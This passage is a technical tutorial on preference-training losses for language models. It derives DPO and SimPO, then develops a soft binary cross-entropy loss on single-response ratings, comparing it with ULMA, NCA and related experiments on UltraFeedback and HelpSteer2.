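# Training language models on single-response labels with soft binary cross-entropy

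## Paired and single-response feedback, and the losses built on pairs

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then to imitate example responses in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually follows these two stages. Developers collect judgments of the model's responses and adjust the model to make the responses people approve of more likely and the others less likely. The standard methods require pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. But much of the feedback people give is a label on a single response. Training on such labels requires a different loss (the number that training tries to minimize), though most of its parts come from the pairwise methods.

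### One prompt, three forms of feedback

A user asks a model how to get candle wax out of a wool jumper. One response advises freezing the wax and scraping it off, and another recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. Someone who sees both can mark the first as chosen and the second as rejected, which is paired feedback. A user who received only the first might press a thumbs-up, or a rater might give it 4 out of 5. Both labels are unpaired feedback because neither needs a second response.

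Pairs often come from annotators whom developers hire through data vendors. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. Chatbot companies also sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from people using a deployed system. Ratings come from annotators following written guidelines, or from judge models, which are language models prompted to grade other models' output. Judge models can also pick the better of two responses.

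Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO*, a paper on training with single good or bad labels, that pairs are scarce and expensive, while yes-or-no labels on single responses are more abundant and cheaper to collect. Even so, according to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings mostly as metadata.

Requiring pairs discards data. It excludes prompts with only one response, as is usual in a thumbs-up log, and prompts whose responses are tied. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had human ratings for two responses to each of roughly 10,100 training prompts. To form pairs, the paper dropped every prompt whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating. This left 7,221 pairs and removed nearly three in ten prompts, or around 5,800 rated responses.

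A paired label also doesn't record how good either response is. The rater only judged the chosen response better than the other one, and they may both be wrong. When a developer converts ratings to chosen and rejected, a 5 paired with a 4 gets the same label as a 5 paired with a 1.

Ratings can also miss differences between responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response and then compared the two. Where the helpfulness ratings were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. So some ties in rated data appear only because a five-point scale is too coarse to record the preference.

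### From log-probabilities to Bradley-Terry

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

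$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41. Token log-probabilities are never positive, so their sum is very low for long responses, whatever their quality. A 300-token response that averages −0.8 per token has a log-probability of −240.

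A score built from log-probabilities can be any real number, while a label such as "good" or "better" is a yes or a no. The logistic function connects the two by squeezing any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function maps a score of 0 to a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 to 0.88, and a score of −2 to 0.12. Its inverse, the logit, maps a probability $t$ back to the score $\log(t/(1-t))$.

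Binary cross-entropy then measures how badly a predicted probability $p$ fits a label $t$, with $t = 1$ for yes and $t = 0$ for no:

$$-\,t \log p - (1 - t)\log(1 - p)$$

If the score is 2, so that $p$ is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 when the label is yes and 2.13 when it is no. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss. The formula also works when $t$ is between 0 and 1, which makes soft targets possible.

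Pairwise methods need one more piece, a link between the quality of two responses and the chance that someone prefers the first. The usual choice is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. Rewards of 3 and 1 give the first response an 88% chance of winning, and so do rewards of 103 and 101, because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards.

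Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is binary cross-entropy with the label always set to 1, because the chosen response always comes first. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A reward of 4 on one prompt therefore need not mean a better response than a reward of 2 on another. This is harmless for paired training, but a thumbs-up rates one response on its own, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the absolute level of that response's reward.

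### Deriving DPO

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both stages and train the language model on the pairs themselves. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as the older recipe. For each prompt, find the model $\pi$ that maximises

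$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference, even when moving away would increase the reward.

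Putting both terms under one average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

The trick is to fold the reward into the denominator. Multiply each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so that responses with high rewards gain weight, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

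$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, the optimum is $\pi^*$.

This is an exact answer that nobody can compute directly. The sum in $Z(x)$, the partition function, runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, responses of exactly 300 tokens alone contribute $10^{1500}$ terms. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

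$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the log-ratio score, which depends only on how much more or less probable the response became. The second is the partition term, which is the same for every response to a given prompt.

Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimum then gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so their log-ratio scores are 0.28 and −0.72. Each score is below its reward by the partition term, 0.72, and adding that term recovers the rewards. The difference between the scores is 1 even without the partition term, which matches the difference between the rewards.

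That difference is all Bradley-Terry asks for. Substitute the expression for the reward into $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, and the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel (with a single label there is no second copy, and the partition term remains). Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum $\pi^*$, and write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the log-ratio scores that the chosen and rejected responses then get. The DPO loss on the pair is

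$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the same route from closed-form optimum to loss.

Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model. At the start of training the two models are identical, both scores are 0, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)$. The weight is $0.88\beta$ when the rejected response scores 2 higher than the chosen one, and $0.12\beta$ when it scores 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Their default for $\beta$ was 0.1.

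The derivation assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which does not allow ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of including near-ties in DPO training data. In their translation experiments, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs lowered translation quality and kept the model closer to the reference. When they replaced Bradley-Terry with either of two extensions that allow ties, published in 1967 and 1970, the same pairs no longer lowered quality. Ties therefore contain usable information, but the standard loss cannot represent them. Meta discarded pairs with similar responses when training its 2024 Llama 3 models.

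### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, kept the logistic loss on a difference of two scores and changed what goes into the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $a_w$ is the chosen response's log-probability divided by its length in tokens, and $a_l$ is the same average for the rejected response.

Meng and colleagues replace the log-ratio score with a length-normalised score, $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token under the trained model. This removes the need for a reference model, which saves memory and computation. They also object that DPO's score doesn't match how a model generates text, which involves no reference model and is guided roughly by the average log-probability. DPO's score can rank a pair correctly even when the rejected response has the higher average. They found that after DPO training,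 the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens corrects for response length. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The rejected response has the higher sum (−120 against −180) only because it is shorter, even though the chosen response has the higher average.

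The other change is the margin $\gamma$, which sets how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. With $\beta = 2$, the example above gives a difference of 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. Subtracting a margin of 1 lowers the difference to −0.4 and raises the loss to 0.91, so the pair keeps influencing the model's updates for longer. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and they saw quality fall when the margin grew too large. Their $\beta$ is not comparable to DPO's because it multiplies an average rather than a sum.

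Meng and colleagues chose SimPO's score because it matches the metric that guides generation, rather than deriving it from the KL-penalised objective. The loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. They report that a small learning rate and varied training data still kept drift low in their experiments, but this is not guaranteed.

In 2024 SimPO looked like a clear improvement on DPO, beating it by up to 6.4 and 7.5 percentage points on two chat benchmarks, but most of that lead disappeared in later work. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave a range of such methods the same starting models and tuned each one with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The design choice that mattered most was whether the loss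 compares the two responses or scores each on its own, and comparing them worked better. All the losses in that study were trained on paired data, however, so the result concerns the form of the loss and doesn't show what happens when no pairs exist.

DPO and SimPO belong to a large family of methods built on score differences. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, analysed 33 preference-training methods and reduced 25 of them to this common form. KTO and BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization), the two methods in the set designed for single good or bad labels, did not reduce to it.

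### UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2

Much of the evidence on training with ratings comes from two datasets. Both contain a rating for every response, so researchers can use the data as single labels or as pairs.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Each instruction went to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of every score, and gave a reason each time. To make pairs, later users commonly take the highest-rated response as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected.

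HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, is smaller and human-rated. It has 10,681 prompts, each with two responses, and most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement on helpfulness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and dropped the responses with the widest disagreement. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations. Its average helpfulness rating is 2.87, well above the scale's midpoint of 2.

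Neither dataset's responses were rated in isolation. GPT-4 saw all four responses to an instruction at once when it gave the UltraFeedback scores, and HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, in both cases to make the ratings more consistent. Cui and colleagues also collected an overall score for each response separately. A reward model trained with those scores predicted human preferences less accurately than one trained with the jointly assigned scores on one of four test sets (62.0% against 65.2%), and was about as accurate on the rest. They suggest that cross-reference between responses may partly explain the difference. A user who presses a thumbs-up has usually seen only one response, so results from these datasets probably slightly overstate how well single-label training would work on such feedback.

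### What a win rate measures

Papers on preference training report most of their results as win rates. The trained model and a fixed baseline model both answer a list of prompts, a judge model compares each pair of answers, and the win rate is the share that the trained model wins. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Its win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to preferring the trained model's answer, so at 50% the judge favors neither model overall. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 technical prompts and an older GPT-4 as baseline. MT-Bench, which is often reported alongside them, has no baseline, and its judge rates each answer from 1 to 10.

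Judges are often biased toward longer answers, which is the best known of their biases. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the same model to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long. With this correction, the same change of prompt raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with the model ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate is still used, including by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

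The wording of the judge's prompt also affects win rates. In the DPO paper's summarisation test, DPO's win rate against a model trained with reinforcement learning was 47% when GPT-4 judged with a simple prompt, 54% when the prompt also asked about conciseness, and 58% with human raters. GPT-4 agreed with people on about two-thirds of individual comparisons, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. Gaps of a few points between methods deserve little weight, especially across papers with different judges or baselines.

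A win rate is also a paired measurement. It records which of two answers a judge preferred, but not whether either was acceptable, which is what a thumbs-up records.

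## The soft cross-entropy loss on one labelled response

DPO and SimPO compare the scores of two responses. When a single response is labelled with a thumbs-up or a rating, the loss has to compare its score with the label instead, and binary cross-entropy can do this.

### The loss and one training step

Take a response with score $s$, which can be a log-ratio score or a length-normalised one. Subtract an offset $\delta$, the score that counts as neutral, and treat $\sigma(s-\delta)$ as the predicted probability that a rater approves of the response. The label supplies a target $t$. A plain thumbs-up gives 1, a plain thumbs-down gives 0, and a middling rating gives something in between. The loss is

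$$\mathcal{L}(s, t) = -\,t \log \sigma(s-\delta) - (1-t) \log \sigma(\delta - s)$$

This is the binary cross-entropy formula with $p = \sigma(s-\delta)$, since $1-\sigma(z)$ equals $\sigma(-z)$.

Because the loss is linear in $t$, a soft target has the same effect as a split vote. If three users vote a response up and one votes it down, the average of their four losses, each with a target of 1 or 0, equals the loss for a single label with $t = 0.75$.

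One training step with the log-ratio score looks like this in Python-style pseudocode:

```
def training_step(batch, model, ref_model, beta, delta):
    losses = []
    for x, y, t in batch:            # prompt, response, target in [0, 1]
        logp = response_logprob(model, x, y)      # sum over y's tokens
        with no_grad():
            logp_ref = response_logprob(ref_model, x, y)
        s = beta * (logp - logp_ref)
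        z = s - delta
        losses.append(-t * logsigmoid(z) - (1 - t) * logsigmoid(-z))
    mean(losses).backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The step needs two log-probabilities per response, while DPO needs four per pair. The reference log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once before training. The function `logsigmoid` computes $\log\sigma(z)$ directly, which avoids taking the logarithm of a number that has rounded to zero.

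With SimPO's score, the line for `s` becomes `beta * logp / len(y)` and the code no longer needs a reference model. That score is never positive, so the offset must be negative for any response to get a predicted approval above 0.5.

### The gradient as weighted fine-tuning

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$. Applying this to both terms gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = -t\,\big(1-\sigma(s-\delta)\big) + (1-t)\,\sigma(s-\delta) = \sigma(s-\delta) - t$$

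So the derivative is the predicted approval minus the target. The model's parameters affect a log-ratio score only through $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and gradient descent therefore moves them in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\big(t - \sigma(s-\delta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning on $y$ follows the direction of the last factor, always with a weight of 1. Here the weight is $\beta(t - \sigma(s-\delta))$, which is positive when the predicted approval is below the target and negative when it is above. A positive weight gives an ordinary fine-tuning step at reduced strength, while a negative weight makes the response less likely.

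Log-ratio scores start at 0, so with $\delta = 0$ every predicted approval starts at 0.5. A response with a target of 0.9 starts with a weight of $0.4\beta$, and one with a target of 0.2 starts with $-0.3\beta$.

With a soft target, the sign of the weight can also change during training. A response with $t = 0.75$ starts with a weight of $0.25\beta$. Updates on similar responses might raise its score to 2, where the predicted approval is 0.88. The weight is then $-0.13\beta$, and the next update on this response lowers its probability. This can't happen with hard labels, because the weight is positive at every score if $t = 1$ and negative at every score if $t = 0$.

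### Finite and infinite optima

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means $\sigma(s-\delta) = t$, or

$$s^* = \delta + \log\frac{t}{1-t} = \delta + \text{logit}(t)$$

The second derivative, $\sigma(s-\delta)(1-\sigma(s-\delta))$, is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The loss there is $-t\log t-(1-t)\log(1-t)$, which is 0.56 for a target of 0.75 and 0.69 for a target of 0.5. Training curves from different datasets are easier to compare after subtracting this minimum loss, because a dataset full of middling ratings will show a high loss even when the model fits it perfectly.

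When the target is 0 or 1, no finite score minimises the loss. With $t = 1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(s-\delta)$, which falls towards zero as the score rises, so every update on the response still raises its probability, though by less and less. With $t = 0$, updates lower the score in the same way.

The log-ratio score cannot rise above $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, because a log-probability cannot exceed 0. It has no lower limit, because a probability can get arbitrarily close to zero.

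### A worked example with β = 0.1

Let $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$ and $t = 0.75$ for a 200-token response. The logit of 0.75 is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The score is a tenth of the change in log-probability, so the loss is lowest when the log-probability rises by about 11 nats (units of natural logarithm). The whole response is then $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as probable as it was under the reference model.

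Spread over 200 tokens, this increase is only 0.055 nats per token, enough to raise a token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.53.

Other targets work out as follows, for the same $\beta$, offset and length:

| Target $t$ | Optimal score | Change in log-probability (nats) | Change per token (nats) | Weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.10 | −11 | −0.055 | $-0.25\beta$ |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
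| 0.75 | 1.10 | 11 | 0.055 | $0.25\beta$ |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22 | 0.11 | $0.4\beta$ |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 | 0.23 | $0.49\beta$ |
| 1 | none | no limit | no limit | $0.5\beta$ |

Giving a response a target of 0.5 is different from leaving it out of the data. The response's weight is zero at first, but if training on other responses shifts its probability, the loss pulls that probability back towards the reference model's.

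The targets 0.99 and 1 have very different optima but give an example almost the same weight at the start of training. Even 0.75 and 1 initially differ only in weight, by a factor of two. A soft target's finite optimum matters once scores have moved far from zero. In a short run with a small learning rate, most scores stay near zero, so a soft target mainly sets the weight and direction of each example's update.

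The size of the change depends heavily on $\beta$. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a change of 22 nats at $\beta = 0.05$ and 110 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. Published experiments have used both values of $\beta$.

The change per token depends on the response's length. Over 20 tokens, a gain of 11 nats averages 0.55 per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 1.7. If the reference model already gives that response a log-probability of −8, the gain can't exceed 8 nats. The score can then reach at most 0.8, for a predicted approval of 0.69, which is below the response's target.

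### Pointwise DPO and ULMA

The idea of predicting each label separately is older than DPO. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained preference models, which score a text through an extra output layer. They used a pairwise loss throughout so that one architecture could serve both ranked and binary data, but remarked that for binary correctness, such as whether code passes its tests, it would be better to predict whether each example is correct. Their remark concerns a separate scoring model, not a language model's own log-probabilities.

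In December 2023, Cai, Song and colleagues applied the idea to the log-ratio score in *ULMA*. They assume that each label $z$ is a Bernoulli variable that is "good" with probability $\sigma(r(x,y))$, where $r$ is a hidden reward. The negative log-likelihood of the labels is then binary cross-entropy. They replace the reward with DPO's expression for it, the log-ratio score plus the partition term $\beta\log Z(x)$. The result, which they call pointwise DPO, is the loss above with targets of 0 and 1 and an offset of $-\beta\log Z(x)$.

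Cai and colleagues set the partition term $Z(x)$ to 1. They justify this by expanding $e^{r/\beta}$ to first order and assuming that the average reward is zero. The expansion is a poor approximation at their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, where a reward of 1 makes $r/\beta$ equal to 10. They also tried values of $\log Z$ from −1 to 1 and saw little change, but at this $\beta$ those values shift the score by at most 0.1.

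Their gradient analysis shows that pointwise DPO weights each response by its own score, while DPO gives both responses in a pair the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)$. In pointwise DPO, a good response has the weight $\beta(1-\sigma(s))$ and a bad one has $-\beta\,\sigma(s)$. Suppose the chosen response still scores 0 while the rejected one has fallen to −4. DPO's weight for the pair is then only $0.018\beta$, so the chosen response's score barely changes. Pointwise DPO also gives the rejected response a weight of size $0.018\beta$, but it gives the chosen one $0.5\beta$.

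Pointwise DPO has separate weights for good and bad examples, so the two can be treated differently. ULMA (Unified Language Model Alignment) does this by applying plain supervised fine-tuning to the good examples and keeping the logistic term for the bad ones. Cai and colleagues reason that a model should fully imitate a high-quality response, but should make all bad responses unlikely without focusing too much on the particular ones in its data. The change also shifts the balance between the two kinds of example. At the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$, pointwise DPO weights both kinds by 0.05. ULMA's formula gives the good examples a weight of 1, 20 times that of the bad ones, so some of ULMA's advantage may come from this ratio.

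They tested the methods on Vicuna-v1.5, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, over four datasets:

- HH contains Anthropic's pairs of responses judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the pointwise methods, the chosen response became a good example and the rejected one a bad example.
- Golden HH is the same set with GPT-4's answers in place of the chosen responses.
- QA-feedback contains answers that people had marked as wrong, along with their corrections.
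- Red-team contains people's attempts to make a model misbehave, each with a rating from 0 to 4 for how far it succeeded. Each prompt has a single dialogue, so DPO cannot use this set.

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference responses. The scores below are the share of wins and ties on harmlessness, or on helpfulness for QA-feedback, with 95% confidence intervals from three training runs.

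| Method | HH | Golden HH | QA-feedback | Red-team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | – |
| Pointwise DPO | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| ULMA | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |

DPO and pointwise DPO score too closely to tell apart on any of the three datasets they share. ULMA scores highest on every dataset, though its interval always overlaps with that of pointwise DPO. All the methods used the same $\beta$ of 0.1. Given Gorbatovski and colleagues' results with tuned methods, DPO and pointwise DPO may perform differently from each other once tuned.

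In a second experiment, models were trained on only good or only bad examples. With good examples alone, plain fine-tuning scored 0.86 on HH and the logistic loss 0.82. With bad examples alone, the logistic loss scored 0.74, against 0.64 for minimising the responses' log-probability. The gap was wider on QA-feedback, at 0.57 against 0.41. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 12.9 with the logistic loss and 47.8 without it. The logistic loss may do better on bad examples because its gradient weight shrinks as a response's score falls, whereas plain minimisation keeps pushing the response down with the same weight.

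For graded labels, Cai and colleagues used squared error between the rating and the reward, and added plain fine-tuning on the dialogues rated 0, where the attack had failed. They note that squared error is not always a good choice and suggest converting the ratings to binary labels instead. The results in the red-team column therefore come from regression, and soft cross-entropy targets don't appear anywhere in the paper.

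### Later experiments with hard labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used cross-entropy on the log-ratio score to train a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution without needing step labels. They took 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, labelled each solution only as correct or incorrect, and trained with $\beta = 0.05$. After training, the log-ratio over a step's tokens is that step's score.

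In the test of the scorers, three other models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the scorer picked one. The average accuracy was 48.4% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with DPO and 45.7% with KTO. Giving each problem equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions raised the accuracy with cross-entropy to 49.0%. Cross-entropy also produced a useful scorer from one solution per problem, where DPO has no pairs to train on.

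But the same training made the model worse at writing solutions. It directly solved 45.2% of 500 problems before training and 28.6% after training with cross-entropy. DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, lowered the figure further, to 25.8%, so single labels can't be the whole cause. Only KTO improved the model, to 46.6%, though it was the worst of the three at scoring responses. A model can learn to separate good responses from bad ones by their log-ratios and still write worse responses, so a falling loss is weak evidence of better output.

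Later work has used the hard-label loss mostly to train scoring models. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a reinforcement learning method from 2025 that updates its log-ratio scorer during training with binary cross-entropy on whether each final answer was right. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME works only on tasks with binary outcomes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports a newer scorer that locates errors in solutions better than the one from Yuan and colleagues.

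### The nearest tests of soft targets

When labels are graded, researchers have tended to switch to squared error, as ULMA did. *AgentRM* (2025) uses it for scores that measure how much of a task an AI agent completed. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) goes further and wrongly states that cross-entropy cannot be used with scores between 0 and 1. The loss and its gradient are well defined for every such target.

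Wang and colleagues trained the same models on HelpSteer2 with cross-entropy on binary labels and with squared error on the ratings. The ratings gave better results on most benchmarks, but the squared-error runs used three times the $\beta$ and six times the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either the labels or the loss.

The closest published relative of the soft loss is NCA, from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. It takes $K$ rated responses to one prompt and converts their ratings $r_i$ into weights that sum to one,

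$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best response. The loss for response $i$ is

$$-\,w_i \log\sigma(s_i) - \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-s_i)$$

A little algebra shows that this is soft binary cross-entropy with $\delta = 0$, multiplied by $w_i + 1/K$, with the target

$$t_i = \frac{w_i}{w_i + 1/K}$$

Four responses rated 8, 7, 6 and 5 get targets of 0.72, 0.49, 0.26 and 0.11 when $\alpha$ is 1. At the default $\alpha$ of 0.01, the best response gets 0.8 and the rest get almost 0, assuming the ratings are kept on their original ten-point scale, so the default loses nearly all the gradation. The targets are also relative to the group. Four responses all rated 9 get 0.5 each, as do four all rated 2. A response alone in its group always gets 0.5, so NCA can't use a log of single thumbs-up labels.

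On UltraFeedback, NCA won 59.4% of comparisons against DPO in a human preference study. But NCA used all four responses to each prompt, while DPO used two. When Chen and colleagues trained DPO on the best response paired with each of the other three, it beat ordinary DPO 58.1% of the time. Most of NCA's lead could therefore come from the extra responses.

They also varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 3.33, which moves the targets from nearly 0 or 1 to fairly close to 0.5. MT-Bench scores depended less on $\alpha$ than on $\beta$. This is the closest thing to a direct test of how soft the targets should be, and it suggests that softness made only a modest difference on that benchmark.

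A second comparison trained both methods on the same pairs of responses, covering mathematics, coding and reasoning. With two responses and a very small $\alpha$, NCA's target is 2/3 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. The chosen response's log-probability therefore has a finite optimum, a gain of 6.9 nats at the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, NCA raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 24.5% to 35.7%, while DPO raised it to 25.5%. With a larger model, NCA raised the average from 56.3% to 57.9%, while DPO lowered it to 50.1%.

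These gaps are large, but NCA differs from DPO in two ways, since it scores each response separately and uses a target below 1 for the chosen response. Chen and colleagues did not run the same loss with a target of 1, so their results don't show how much the soft target contributes. They also used the same $\beta$ for both methods, and tuning it might narrow the gaps.

None of these papers trains a language model with cross-entropy against a target taken from a single response's rating, though other work may. The finite optimum and the changing sign of the weight follow from the formula, but only experiments can show whether they lead to better responses. A direct test would compare soft targets, binarised labels and squared error on the same model and ratings, with $\beta$ and the learning rate tuned separately for each.

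## Turning ratings into soft targets

Testing soft targets requires a rule for converting a rating, such as 4 out of 5, into a number between 0 and 1 for the loss. Several rules are possible, and they lead to quite different optima. Which rule makes sense depends on what the number is supposed to mean.

### Two meanings of 0.75

A target of 0.75 can be an approval share, meaning that three in four raters would press thumbs-up. It can also be a scale position, meaning that the response got a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is three-quarters of the way up. The two numbers often differ for the same response. If every rater finds a recipe correct but slightly dull, its scale position might be 0.75 and its approval share 1.

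Cross-entropy is a likelihood only for approval shares. Suppose each of $n$ raters approves of a response with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $k$ of them do. The probability of their votes is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Its negative logarithm, divided by $n$, is

$$-\frac{k}{n}\log p - \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\log(1-p)$$

This is soft binary cross-entropy with $t = k/n$, so minimising it finds the approval probability that makes the observed votes most likely. Dividing by $n$ makes 3 approvals out of 4 count as much as 75 out of 100. Multiplying each response's loss by its number of raters restores the difference in weight.

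A position on a rating scale doesn't come from such votes. For the loss to be a negative log-likelihood for ratings, the sum of $p^t(1-p)^{1-t}$ over the five possible ratings would have to be the same for every $p$. With targets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the sum is 2.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.0 at $p = 0.9$. Training still works, because if raters give one response different ratings, the average loss is lowest where the predicted approval equals the mean target. But the model has learned a mean position on a scale whose steps somebody chose, and calling that a probability of approval is hard to justify.

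Ordinal regression, an older statistical method for ordered categories, does give ratings a likelihood. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe it before adapting it to pairs. For ratings from 1 to 5, it places four thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3 < \zeta_4$ along the score and sets

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

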